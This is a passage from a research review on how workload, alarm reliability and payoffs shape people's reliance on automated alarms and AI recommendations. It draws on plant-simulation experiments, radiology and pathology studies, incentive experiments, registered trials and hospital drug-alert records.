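In the second experiment, 80 students could cross-check any container by opening an image that always showed the right answer. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they could not work on the orders. Manzey and colleagues expected most checks at a predictive value of 0.5, where an alarm leaves the most uncertainty, and few at 0.1 or 0.9. But checking was the most common response to alarms at every value from 0.1 to 0.7. Even when 90% of the alarms were false, no student ignored nearly all of them. Following an alarm without checking it was more common than checking only at 0.9.

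The option to check therefore nearly eliminated the cry-wolf effect. It also led students to handle 98% of alarms correctly when the predictive value was 0.1, compared with 82% when it was 0.7, because at 0.7 they followed more alarms without checking them.

Judging by the points, the frequent checking of weak alarms, which Manzey and colleagues call "over-checking", seems to have been wasteful only for the weakest alarms. In the three groups with predictive values of 0.5 or less, students completed an average of 61 orders per block of 100 containers, compared with 75 in the first experiment, a difference worth 21 points. At a predictive value of 0.1, a block contains about four true alarms, and catching a fault instead of missing it is worth 4 points, so checking every alarm gains at most 16 points over ignoring them all. At 0.3, there are about 14 true alarms and the gain is about 58 points.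 This estimate is rough because it compares different students and uses the average loss of orders for all three groups.

An unreliable alarm can add to a person's load. *Operators’ Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2012) tested people in a flight simulation where an alarm supported one of three tasks. Those with the least reliable alarm, which was right about 69% of the time, paid more attention to the task it supported and did relatively worse on one of the tasks without an alarm.

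In the third plant experiment, 60 students had to check two readings instead of one, which lengthened each check to about 14 seconds. They made somewhat fewer checks, but the pattern across predictive values hardly changed. They completed about 59 orders, the same as students in the first block of the second experiment. The longer check seems to have interfered little with their other work, which may be why they kept using it.

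### Adding a third task

The fourth experiment gave another 60 students a third task, replacing coolant by opening and closing valves in the right order. Each replacement took at least 40 seconds and earned 7.5 points. The table shows the most common response to an alarm in each experiment.

| Experiment | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no check available | Ignore | Ignore all or follow some | Follow some | Follow | Follow |
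| 2: check available | Check | Check | Check | Check | Follow |
| 3: slower check | Check | Check | Check | Check | Follow |
| 4: check available, third task | Ignore | Check | Check | Follow | Follow |

With three tasks, students checked mainly where the alarm left them most uncertain, as the researchers had originally expected. They also checked fewer green lights. When 93% of green lights were correct, students checked about 40% of them in the second experiment but only about 9% in the fourth.

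The busier students' responses were closer to the stated probabilities, but they didn't necessarily give probability more weight. Students who check a container learn the answer and no longer need the predictive value. It influences the decision more when students don't check, because they then have no other information.

The third task also meant that students gave up more points when they spent time checking. Students in the fourth experiment earned about 88 points from coolant and 75 from orders, while those in the first block of the second experiment earned about 88 from orders alone, so time away from the alarms was worth nearly twice as many points. That is a good reason to skip the least useful checks, but almost doubling the length of a check in the third experiment had far less effect. The coolant task may have used up attention and memory as well as time, or students may have found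 an unfinished task harder to disregard than a slow check. The experiments can't separate these explanations.

Fewer checks meant more errors could go uncaught. When 18% of containers are faulty, the alarm system clears about 3.6 faulty containers in every 100. If students pick green lights to check at random, checking 40% of them leaves about 2.2 of those faults uncaught, and checking 9% leaves 3.3. At a predictive value of 0.1, a student who ignores every alarm makes the right decision on 90% of the alarms but lets through all five faulty containers in every 100, including the four that the system flagged.

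*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* provides more direct evidence about errors that a machine misses. People were less likely to resolve conflicts that the automation had missed when their workload or fatigue was higher than usual for them. The study compared each person with themselves, so these results don't simply reflect differences in ability. But they don't prove that load caused the failures, since a difficult stretch of work could both raise workload and make the conflicts harder to resolve.

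With the third task in the plant, students followed more alarms when the probability that an alarm was right was 0.7, but ignored more when it was 0.1. They were moving towards whichever answer was more likely to be right, rather than becoming more accepting of the alarm system in general. This may help explain two earlier studies that Manzey and colleagues cite, in which higher workload led people to follow decision aids more often. Those aids were right about 60–70% of the time, and at that accuracy people would follow the aid more often whether they were shifting towards acceptance in general or towards the likelier answer.

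*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) reports a study of 17 US Army aviators who managed four tasks at once, with prompts suggesting that they hand a task to automation. Their workload ratings averaged 20.8 when they accepted a prompt and 15.9 when they did not. Their use of the automation did not differ significantly between 70% and 90% reliability, but both figures are well above one half. The prompts also appeared when performance had dropped, so the aviators may have accepted them because they were already struggling.

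People may also respond less to reliability when they have to work it out for themselves. In the driving experiments in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored warning cues of both high and low reliability. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* suggests that busy people may stop tracking a machine's performance and fall back on earlier judgments. The plant experiments could not test this because students had learned the predictive value before the third task began.

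The evidence from the plant has other weaknesses. The effect of workload comes from comparing separate experiments with different students, 16 per group in the second experiment and 12 per group in the fourth. The pattern of checking changed by a statistically significant amount for both alarms and green lights, but the researchers did not randomly assign students to low or high workload. Each student also saw only one predictive value, so the results can't show how strongly any individual responded to probability. Following an alarm took only a click or two, but in a real plant it might take hours of work, so the students may have followed strong alarms more readily than real operators would.

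### Why people guarded against misses

The plant experiments can't show whether load makes people give less weight to payoff, because a missed fault and a needless rework always carried the same penalty. Students would have made the same choices whether they weighed the payoffs or ignored them.

Even so, students were more willing to risk needless rework than a missed fault. In the second experiment, those with a predictive value of 0.9 followed most alarms unchecked, accepting a 10% risk of needless rework, but those with a predictive value of 0.1 checked most alarms to avoid a 10% risk of missing a fault. This asymmetry persisted with the third task. In the fourth experiment, students checked significantly more alarms at a predictive value of 0.3 than at 0.7, although the best unchecked response had a 30% chance of being wrong in both cases.

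The chemical plant setting may have influenced participants, since missing a fault there sounds dangerous regardless of the points at stake. Günzler and Manzey (2013) tested this in *Asymmetries in Human Tolerance of Uncertainty in Interaction with Alarm Systems*, using a low-risk monitoring task and a system called an "assistant". People whose assistant was right 10% of the time put a lot of effort into checking, while those whose assistant was right 90% of the time did not. This pattern was almost identical to the one in the chemical plant task, so the dangerous setting can't be the whole explanation.

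Günzler and Manzey interpret the result as a general bias towards agreeing with a machine. People may find it easier to accept a mistake made by following its advice than one made by overruling it. But in both experiments, ignoring an alarm meant both overruling the machine and risking a miss, so people could have been trying to avoid either one.

Responses to all-clears help to separate the motive of agreeing with the machine from the motive of avoiding a miss, because accepting an all-clear means agreeing while risking a miss. Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, showed 72 students a blurry grid of nine digits for one second and asked whether it contained a 3. An aid gave its own answer, and students could give up 2 points for a second look. A correct decision earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 10. For one group, the aid was right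 80% of the time both when it reported a 3 and when it reported none. These students still took a second look more often when it reported none.

A wish to avoid misses would produce this difference, but a bias towards agreement would not. Another possible reason is that students were less sure when the aid reported no 3, because seeing a 3 settles the question, while failing to see one in a single second does not. This could not have happened in the plant, where students had only the lights to rely on until they checked.

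Wiczorek and Meyer also told half the students that they were screening for cancer and the other half that they were sorting types of tissue. The points were the same for both groups, but students in the cancer group took more second looks, especially after all-clears. The description mattered mainly when the aid was prone to false alarms. People seem to bring their own view of the stakes to an experiment, so researchers who assume that participants care only about the points may misjudge how much weight participants give to payoff. The experiment did not vary workload, so it can't show whether busy people would respond less to the description.

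*Automation trust increases under high-workload multitasking scenarios involving risk* (Sato, Yamani and colleagues, 2019) varied both workload and stakes. Forty people tracked a moving target while watching a set of gauges with an alarm that was right 70% of the time. The researchers told half of them they would have to repeat the experiment if they did badly. That group trusted the alarm's performance slightly more when the tracking task was harder, while the others tended to trust it slightly less. However, the harder task did not noticeably raise people's own ratings of their workload. The threat applied to poor performance in general, so it gave people no reason to treat a missed fault as worse than a false alarm.

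## Experiments with AI recommendations under time pressure and changed penalties

Unlike an alarm, which only sounds or stays silent, many AI systems give a probability for each case, and the people who receive it usually have evidence of their own. How they use the probability when they have plenty of time is a baseline for judging the effect of load. The most detailed evidence on this comes from radiologists.

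### How radiologists use an AI's probability

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Besides the X-ray, they saw an AI's probability for each possible finding, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The radiologists then gave their own probability for each finding and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The researchers judged accuracy against the averaged opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

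By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities narrowed the gap between their answers and the AI's by about 18%, but their accuracy did not improve on average. They did better when the AI's probability for a finding was near zero and worse when it was middling. They also took about 4% longer with the AI.

Agarwal and colleagues explain these results with a model of how radiologists update their beliefs:

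ln(final odds) = d × ln(own odds) + b × ln(AI's evidence).

"AI's evidence" is the factor by which the AI's score should change the odds of disease. Someone who gives full weight to both the AI's evidence and their own has a b and a d of 1. The radiologists had a b of 0.26 for the AI's evidence and a d of 0.88 for their own, so they gave the AI's evidence about 30% as much weight as their own. The paper calls this automation neglect. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found it in another experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI advice.

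Suppose that 20% of patients have a certain finding. A radiologist looks at an X-ray, puts the probability at 20%, and then sees that the AI puts it at 40%. The AI's score raises the odds from 1/4 to 2/3, a factor of 2.67. A radiologist who gave full weight to both their own reading and the AI's score would move to 40%, but with the estimated weights, the radiologist moves only to 28%. The radiologists' recommendations implied that they typically considered a false positive half as bad as a missed finding, which puts the threshold for follow-up at 1/3, so the radiologist would recommend follow-up at 40% but not at 28%.

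Giving the AI's score full weight can also be a mistake, because the AI and the radiologist are judging the same image. Suppose the AI usually gives about 50% to images that this radiologist puts at 20%. A score of 40% is then lower than expected, so it should bring the radiologist's estimate down to a little below 20%. A radiologist who treats the score as separate evidence will raise the estimate instead. Agarwal and colleagues found that a model with this second error, which they call signal dependence neglect, fitted the radiologists' answers best. The error also explains why AI scores between 20% and 60% did harm. The radiologists raised their estimates on average after seeing these scores, although the best use of the scores would have lowered them.

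The table below groups the cases by how the radiologist should have responded to the AI's score. Error is the distance between the probability the radiologist gave and the expert verdict (0 or 1), and it averaged 0.22 across the experiment.

| Best response to the AI's score | Share of cases | Change in error after seeing the score |
|---|---|---|
| Move at least as far as the score suggests | 25.1% | −0.095 |
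| Move in that direction, but less far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Move in the opposite direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

The gains and losses almost cancel out, which is why the average accuracy hardly changed.

The radiologists had no time limit and averaged 2.8 minutes per patient, so these errors are a baseline for experiments that add load. If load made radiologists rely more on the AI, they would probably do better in the first group of cases and worse in the last. Knowing only that they followed the AI more often would therefore not be enough to tell whether load had helped or harmed them.

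Some randomly chosen radiologists could also earn a $120 bonus for accuracy. The bonus made no significant difference, so a lack of effort probably doesn't explain the errors. But it rewarded accuracy in general and did not raise the penalty for a missed finding relative to a false positive, so it can't show how much weight the radiologists gave to payoff.

### A ten-second limit

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had only ten seconds per image for half the images. Their reliance on the AI, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.48 without the time limit and 0.54 with it.

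The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because a common genetic test needs at least that share of tumour cells. Out of 560 estimates made with the AI, 29 changed from wrong to correct in line with the AI, and 38 changed from correct to wrong. By this measure, pathologists did not accept wrong advice more often under time pressure, since 19 out of 280 estimates changed from correct to wrong both with and without the time limit.

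In those harmful cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the time limit and 19.4 without it. The researchers conclude that time pressure made the errors more severe. But each condition had only 19 cases, and the errors varied so much in size that the difference could easily be due to chance. The increase from 0.48 to 0.54 covers good and bad advice together, so it doesn't show whether the pathologists became more willing to accept correct advice.

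The increase may not be due to the AI. The measure of reliance divides the change between a person's two estimates by the sum of that change and the remaining distance to the AI's estimate. It does not account for the direction of the change, so a move away from the AI also counts as reliance.

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 30%, the AI's estimate is 50%, and the pathologist disregards it. If the pathologist's second estimate differs from the first by 5 points, up or down at random, the measure averages 0.21. If hurrying doubles that random difference to 10 points, the measure rises to 0.38, although the pathologist still disregards the AI. The average error of the pathologists' estimates without the AI rose from 13.6 to 15.3 points under the time limit, so their estimates may also have become less consistent.

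The study also used a regression to predict the pathologist's second estimate from their first estimate and the AI's. Under the time limit, the coefficient for the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the coefficient for the pathologist's first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. The regression avoids counting moves away from the AI as reliance, but noise can still affect it. A hurried first estimate is a poorer predictor of the second, so the regression may attribute more of the second estimate to the AI. Researchers could check this by asking pathologists to estimate some images twice without the AI, both with and without a time limit.

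If the pathologists did rely more on the AI, doing so does not seem to have made them much less accurate. The time limit raised their average error by 1.7 points when they worked without the AI but only 0.5 points when they worked with it, although the difference between these effects was not statistically significant.

### When the time is short

The effect of a deadline may also depend on when it applies. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separately varied how long people had to look at a problem and how long they had to make their final decision. The effect of the time to look at the problem depended on the task. People were more likely to follow the AI's suggestion when they had more time for the final decision. This result combines good and bad suggestions, so it doesn't show whether hurried people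 avoided bad ones or missed good ones.

This seems to conflict with the result for pathologists, but both groups may have responded to time pressure by relying on whichever answer was easiest to reach, like the students in Schulze and Newell's experiments who chose the easiest key to press. People in the experiment by Cao and colleagues tended to stick with their initial answers, and reconsidering an answer takes time. The pathologists had made their first estimates two weeks earlier, and the AI's estimate was in front of them when they made the second. If this explanation is right, hurried fraud analysts would follow the AI more when its flag appears first than when they have to record their own opinion before seeing it. This is only a conjecture, since the tasks and participants also differed.

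Earlier research also conflicts on how time pressure affects dependence on automation. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites work by Rice and colleagues (2008) in which time pressure increased dependence and work by Rieger and Manzey (2022) in which it reduced dependence. It also describes an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues (2022) in which people predicted students' performance, and those with less time were less able to move away from the AI's prediction.

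The form of the advice can matter too. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), people solved logic puzzles with different kinds of AI assistance. Some kinds became more useful than others under time pressure, which suggests adapting the assistance to the time available. People who generally relied too much on the AI also used the assistance differently from other participants, so an average across everyone could hide opposite responses to the same deadline.

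### Paying people to decide for themselves

Payoffs can affect whether people accept an AI's answer or put in the effort to find their own. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derive a simple rule for this choice. Suppose a correct answer earns γ, a wrong one loses β, and working out an answer alone takes effort worth λ. If the AI is right with probability P_AI and the person would be right with probability P_H, accepting the AI's answer is the better choice when

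P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β).

A person can therefore gain by accepting an answer from an AI that is less accurate than they are. This is a more precise version of Vasconcelos and colleagues' argument that people weigh the effort of checking against the ease of agreeing.

The rule also predicts how load and payoff interact, if working alone takes more effort under load. The table shows how accurate the AI must be before accepting its answer is worthwhile for a person who would be right 80% of the time alone and loses nothing for a wrong answer.

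| Effort of working alone | Correct answer earns 6p | Correct answer earns 60p |
|---|---|---|
| Worth 1p | 63% | 78% |
| Worth 2p | 47% | 77% |

Doubling the effort needed to check an answer matters a lot when the reward for checking is small, but hardly at all when the reward is large. A fraud analyst who weighs effort against reward in this way would accept more of the AI's answers on a busy day, but mainly for small payments. If acceptance rose just as much for large payments, load would be affecting the analyst's decisions in some way other than by making checking harder.

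Holstein and colleagues tested the payoff part of the rule. They gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted pictures. For each picture, people saw the AI's answer and a rough indication of its confidence. They could accept the answer or choose one of 16 categories themselves. One group earned 6p for any correct answer. Another earned 3p, plus a 3p bonus if they had chosen the answer themselves. A third earned 3p, plus a 6p bonus if they had chosen the answer themselves and the AI's confidence was low.

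| | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer where the AI was better | 73% | 30% | 52% |
| Accepted it where people were better | 22% | 15% | 13% |
| Pictures classified | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Share classified correctly | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |

People accepted fewer of the AI's answers under either bonus, whether or not the AI was better than they were. Acceptance fell much more where the AI was better, because people without a bonus already rejected most of its answers where they were better than the AI.

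The paper somewhat overstates the effect by reporting overall acceptance rates of 51% without a bonus, 13% with the fixed bonus and 20% with the targeted one. The 13% can't be a simple average, because the fixed-bonus group accepted at least 15% of the AI's answers in each of the three kinds of picture (the third being those where people and the AI did equally well). The analysis gives more weight to people whose choices varied less, such as anyone who never accepted the AI's answer. Simple averages across the three kinds of picture are about 48% without a bonus, 21% with the fixed bonus and 33% with the targeted one, which is still a large effect.

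The evidence that the targeted bonus improved accuracy is much weaker. The paper reports the gain as highly significant, but it was only 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people per group, a difference normally has to reach about 0.36 standard deviations to be significant. People with the targeted bonus also got through fewer pictures. Multiplying pictures completed by accuracy gives about 15.4 correct answers per person, compared with 16.3 without a bonus. In a queue where unread alerts expire, getting through fewer of them could cancel out any benefit from greater accuracy.

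Some people also collected the bonus without doing the work. They saw the AI's answer before deciding whether to choose for themselves, so they could select the same category. With the fixed bonus, this raised the payment for a correct answer from 3p to 6p. People chose for themselves but gave the AI's answer 45% of the time with the fixed bonus and 17% of the time without one. Some had probably reached the same answer independently, but others said they did it for the money. The share of decisions that matched the AI's recommendation may therefore have changed much less than the acceptance rate did.

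All three groups had five minutes, so the experiment did not deliberately vary load. But people with the targeted bonus reported a higher mental workload than those without a bonus, which may partly explain why they classified fewer pictures. Changing the payoffs can therefore change the load, so researchers need to measure workload under each set of payoffs to separate the two effects.

### Why reliability can matter for only some advice

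When payoffs are unequal, people should respond to some kinds of advice differently from others. In *Knowing When to Pass*, Elder, Canfield and colleagues (2022) had people decide whether to bet that their team would win each of a series of basketball games. The payoffs encouraged betting. Some people got advice from a highly reliable AI, some from a less reliable one, and some got none.

People with the more reliable AI made more accurate decisions and were more likely to follow its advice not to bet, but they were no more likely to follow its advice to bet. This could be a failure to use half of the AI's information or a sensible response to the payoffs.

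Suppose a winning bet gains 2 and a losing one costs 1, so betting is worthwhile if the chance of winning is above 1/3. The table shows the best response to an AI whose advice is right 60% or 80% of the time.

| AI's advice | Right 60% of the time | Right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Bet | 60% chance of winning: bet | 80% chance of winning: bet |
| Don't bet | 40% chance of winning: bet | 20% chance of winning: don't bet |

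Greater reliability changes the best decision only when the advice is not to bet. These payoffs and probabilities are hypothetical, so they show only that the result is compatible with good judgment. Elder and colleagues also found that people undervalued the AI's recommendations, so their decisions were not ideal overall.

The same reasoning applies to the fraud reviewer, whose threshold is 1/6 for flags and 5/6 for all-clears. If the AI improves from 60% to 90% correct, the reviewer should respond differently to all-clears but not to flags. A bank that measured only how often reviewers followed flags might conclude that they were ignoring the improvement.

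Elder and colleagues varied the AI's reliability but not the payoffs or the load. A second group with payoffs that discouraged betting would have been a good test of how much weight participants gave to payoff, because reliability should then have mattered more when the AI advised betting.

### Two trials registered in August 2026

Two trials that had not reported results when registered come closer to studying these factors together. The first is *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, a Clemson University trial in which Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky (2026) planned to have 400 people count objects in pictures, with and without an AI's recommendation. A correct answer earns $0.25, and a wrong one loses $0.125, $0.25 or $0.375, depending on the group. The AI is right two-thirds of the time.

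At the highest penalty, following the AI has an expected value of 2/3 × $0.25 − 1/3 × $0.375, or about $0.04 per task. The next table gives this expected value at each penalty and two other figures that show what the penalty should change.

| Penalty | Expected value of following the AI | Probability of being right needed to make an answer worthwhile | Value of being right 5 percentage points more often over 30 tasks |
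|---|---|---|---|
| $0.125 | $0.125 | 33% | $0.56 |
| $0.25 | $0.083 | 50% | $0.75 |
| $0.375 | $0.042 | 60% | $0.94 |

At every penalty, following the AI is therefore better than giving no answer, and better than giving one's own answer when that answer has less than a two-thirds chance of being right. If counting took no effort, the penalty would not affect whether people should follow the AI. But it does affect how much effort is worthwhile. Someone who could be more accurate than the AI by counting carefully has more reason to do so when the penalty is larger.

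If people follow the AI less often when penalties are higher, it could therefore mean that they are counting more carefully or that they have become wary of the AI without good reason. The trial can help distinguish these explanations because it records people's accuracy and whether they reveal the AI's answer and enter it automatically. Participants also estimate the AI's accuracy, so the researchers can tell whether people misjudged it or failed to take it into account.

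People also say how much they would pay to have the AI for another 30 tasks. If the AI makes someone right 5 percentage points more often, it should be worth two-thirds more to them at the highest penalty than at the lowest, as the last column shows. This tests the weight on payoff directly, but the test is weaker for people the AI helps more, because the price is drawn at random from between $0.05 and $1.05. If the AI improves someone's accuracy by 10 points, it is worth at least $1.13 to them at every penalty, so they should buy it at any price in that range and have little reason to state its value precisely.

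The trial does not vary time pressure, despite the "time constraints" in its title. Everyone gets the same fixed time for each task, so the trial can show how people respond to penalties under a deadline, but not whether the deadline changes that response. The registry entry dates from September 2026, before the main data collection, and contains no results.

The second trial is *Cognitive Load and Reliance on AI Recommendations* (Cao, 2026). The plan is for about 600 people in China and the United States to complete eight reasoning tasks each. The tasks are easy or difficult, and the AI's recommendation is correct or incorrect. The trial does not vary payoffs. Data collection was due to run until November 2026, and the registry entry, from August, has no results.

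The main outcome is accuracy, which can also indicate how often people follow the AI. Suppose someone follows it on 30% of tasks, whether or not it is right, and otherwise relies on their own answer. Their accuracy will be 30 percentage points higher with correct recommendations than with incorrect ones, on both easy and difficult tasks. If the gap is wider on difficult tasks, people's answers depend more on the AI on those tasks.

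That would not necessarily be a mistake, since people should rely more on an aid when a harder task weakens their own evidence. To isolate the effect of load, the trial would need tasks of the same difficulty with and without a second task. The trial also varies whether the AI is right, rather than the probability that it is right. A reviewer can respond to the difference between a 10% flag and a 30% one, but can respond to whether a flag is correct only if something in the case reveals it.

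### Missing combinations

In the table below, a dash means that the factor was not one of the study's treatments.

| Study | Load | Probability | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | — | AI's probability differed between cases | Accuracy bonus for some people |
| *Stuck on Suggestions* | Ten seconds or no limit | — | — |
| Cao and colleagues | Time to look and time to decide | — | — |
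| *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* | Time pressure or none | — | — |
| Holstein and colleagues | — | AI's confidence differed between pictures | Bonus for choosing alone |
| Elder and colleagues | — | High or low reliability | — |
| Chupak and colleagues | — | Fixed at two-thirds | Three penalties |
| Cao, Illinois trial | Easy or difficult task | AI correct or incorrect | — |

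In a master's thesis that combines load with probability, van Rossum (2025) had 74 people judge patterns resembling QR codes, with or without time pressure, using advice that was right 60% or 80% of the time. This design can test whether hurried people respond less to how accurate the advice is. But both kinds of advice were right more often than wrong, like the decision aids in the research on alarms, so a default shift would be hard to distinguish from a move towards the more likely answer.

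None of these studies varies load and payoff separately, so none can test the prediction that a busy person will accept more of the AI's answers mainly when little is at stake. The only loads they use are deadlines and harder questions. The best evidence on the effect of a second task still comes from the simulated chemical plant, where the machine gave only a red or green light.

A more basic limitation of the payoff treatments is that none of them changes the cost of one kind of mistake relative to the other. Agarwal and colleagues rewarded accuracy in general, Holstein and colleagues paid people for choosing alone, and the Clemson trial charges the same penalty for every wrong answer. The cost ratio in the two-weight model would therefore be constant in all three, making the weight on payoff impossible to estimate. A reviewer who ignored the difference between a missed fraud and a needless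 block could still do well in any of them.

Two changes to the Clemson design would fill much of this gap. First, researchers could penalize counting too many objects more than counting too few, which would give people a reason to choose the lower of two plausible answers, and reverse the penalties for another group. Second, they could give everyone a number to remember during half of the tasks. If the penalties shifted people's answers less while they were remembering the number, and changes in accuracy and consistency could not explain the difference, that would be evidence that cognitive load reduces the weight people give to payoff.

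## Records from hospitals and other workplaces

In most experiments so far, people lost points or a small sum for a mistake, and the load ended with the session. Workplace records cover trained staff who respond to alerts and AI recommendations over whole shifts, when a mistake can harm a patient or delete a company's data. But nobody assigns these staff to busy and quiet days at random, and a busy day may bring different cases as well as more of them. Most records also omit the probability that an alert was right and how serious a mistake would be. Researchers can use the records to see that people followed fewer alerts, but they can seldom tell why.

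### Workload, repeated alerts and useless alerts

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) reports on 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at health centres in and around New York City from January 2010 to June 2013. Their records software showed them 1,266,325 reminders, for example that a patient was due a vaccine, and 326,203 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted about 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

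The table compares how often clinicians above and below the median on each measure accepted reminders.

| Measure | Above the median | Below the median |
|---|---|---|
| Visits per year | 21.8% | 20.6% |
| Reminders per visit | 15.8% | 26.7% |
| Share of reminders that were repeats | 17.0% | 25.4% |

After adjustment for other factors, the acceptance rate was 30% lower for each extra reminder per visit and 10% lower for each rise of 5 percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats. The number of visits made no detectable difference.

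That last result is weaker evidence against an effect of workload than it seems, because visits per year measure how much a clinician works, not how busy any particular hour is. A part-timer with a packed clinic counts as lightly loaded. Some other evidence suggests that workload does matter. In a 2009 study by Isaac and colleagues, which Patient Safety Solutions' *Overriding Alerts…Like Surfin' the Web* (2009) summarises, clinicians who wrote more prescriptions accepted fewer drug interaction alerts. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* named time pressure as one cause of alert fatigue, along with poor timing and low relevance.

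The effect of extra reminders may come from a lack of time rather than worse judgment. If clinicians acted on the same number of reminders in every visit, going from the median of 3.2 reminders per visit to 4.2 would cut the acceptance rate by 24%. The estimated cut was 30%, with a margin of error from 18% to 40%, so clinicians may have acted on as many reminders per visit as before. If they picked the most important ones, they were using their time well, but the data included no measure of importance.

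Ancker and colleagues used repeated alerts as a stand-in for uninformative ones, because they could not read a million alerts to judge their value. Clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time overrode later repeats for the same patient 88% of the time, compared with 52% if they had accepted the first. For drug warnings, the figures were 99.9% and 58%. A doctor who has already decided that a patient can safely take two drugs together has little reason to reconsider when the warning returns. Repetition may therefore lower the probability that an alert is useful without changing the weight the doctor gives to probability.

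Exposure alone did not seem to matter much. The researchers followed six new reminders over time, and acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of them, a flu vaccine reminder. Many patients had probably had the vaccine elsewhere by then.

Other studies examined whether alerts were useful. In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers 38,409 alerts of the most severe kind at a large teaching hospital between 2019 and 2021. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them, but pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. Ignoring most alerts can therefore be the right response, as it was for some students in the experiments on the cry-wolf effect.

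Removing useless alerts tends to raise acceptance rates, but this can happen even if nobody's behaviour changes. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it retired irrelevant alerts. If pharmacists had always overridden half the alerts, removing that half would have doubled the acceptance rate from 7% to 14% without any change in how they responded to the rest. Another study they cite provides better evidence because experts judged whether each override was appropriate. The only factor linked to inappropriate overrides was the number of noncritical alerts that appeared at the same time.

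### Two hospitals with different drug alerts

A field test of payoff information would compare staff who are shown how serious each mistake would be with staff who are not. Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009) came close to this in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*. They compared two teaching hospitals that used the same service to check for drug interactions, only one of which graded its alerts by severity. They analysed 31,876 alerts from that hospital and 39,474 from the other, all from February 2004 to February 2005.

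The hospitals differed in more than the information on the screen. Paterno (2006) reports in an earlier thesis, *Presenting Drug Drug Interaction Alerts to Clinicians According to Severity Level*, that every alert at the ungraded hospital interrupted the doctor, who could override it by giving a reason.

| Severity | What the graded hospital's software did | Accepted, graded hospital | Accepted, ungraded hospital |
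|---|---|---|---|
| Most severe | Blocked the order until the doctor dropped one drug | 100% | 34% |
| Moderate | Interrupted the doctor, who could override with a reason | 29% | 10% |
| Mild | Displayed a note that needed no response | Not reported | Not reported |

The 100% acceptance rate isn't evidence about judgment, because doctors had no choice. The moderate alerts allow a fairer comparison, since doctors at both hospitals could override them. But mild alerts didn't interrupt doctors at the hospital that graded its alerts. At 31 clinics with the same three grades, Paterno counted 16,603 alerts, of which 12,760 were mild. If every alert had interrupted doctors, they would have had more than four times as many interruptions. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a conference slide about the hospital comparison, attributes the higher acceptance of moderate alerts to the smaller number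 of interruptions. Because grading changed both the payoff information and the load, the comparison can't separate their effects.

(The summary by Patient Safety Solutions describes the ungraded alerts as not interrupting doctors at all. But AHRQ's *Impact of Tiering on Inpatient DDI Alerts* (2007), another slide from the same conference, agrees with the thesis that they all did.)

The hospitals also had different doctors and patients, which could explain part of the gap. If doctors were right to override most moderate alerts, raising acceptance from 10% to 29% could have done harm.

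The hospital that showed alerts without severity grades provides some evidence about payoff on its own. Its doctors accepted the most severe alerts more than three times as often as the moderate ones. Each alert described the interaction and recommended an action, so they could judge the severity without a grade. They may have been weighing the size of the harm or its probability, since severe interactions may also be more likely. In the study by Isaac and colleagues, by contrast, clinicians were only slightly more likely to accept high-severity alerts than others.

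### AI-assisted readers over the day

Studies of medical imaging can compare the same kind of work early and late in a shift. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* analysed 1,700 examinations at the University of Montreal Hospital Center, 880 of which used an AI that points out possible adenomas (growths that can become cancerous). The table shows the share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma.

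| Place in the doctor's daily list | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| First to third | 49.9% | 39.4% |
| Later | 39.9% | 40.9% |

The AI's apparent benefit disappeared later in the day, as it would if doctors had stopped responding to its alerts. But the evidence is not strong. A rough calculation from the published margins of error gives an extra decline with AI of 11.5 percentage points, with a range from about −1 to 24. The detection rate also can't show whether tired doctors dismissed correct alerts, failed to notice them, or had patients with fewer adenomas.

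*Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, a quasi-randomised trial, found the opposite pattern, with the AI increasing detection by 11.0% before noon and 15.6% after. This may be because tired doctors miss more on their own and so have more to gain from an aid. Together, the two studies don't establish whether doctors use the AI better or worse as the day goes on.

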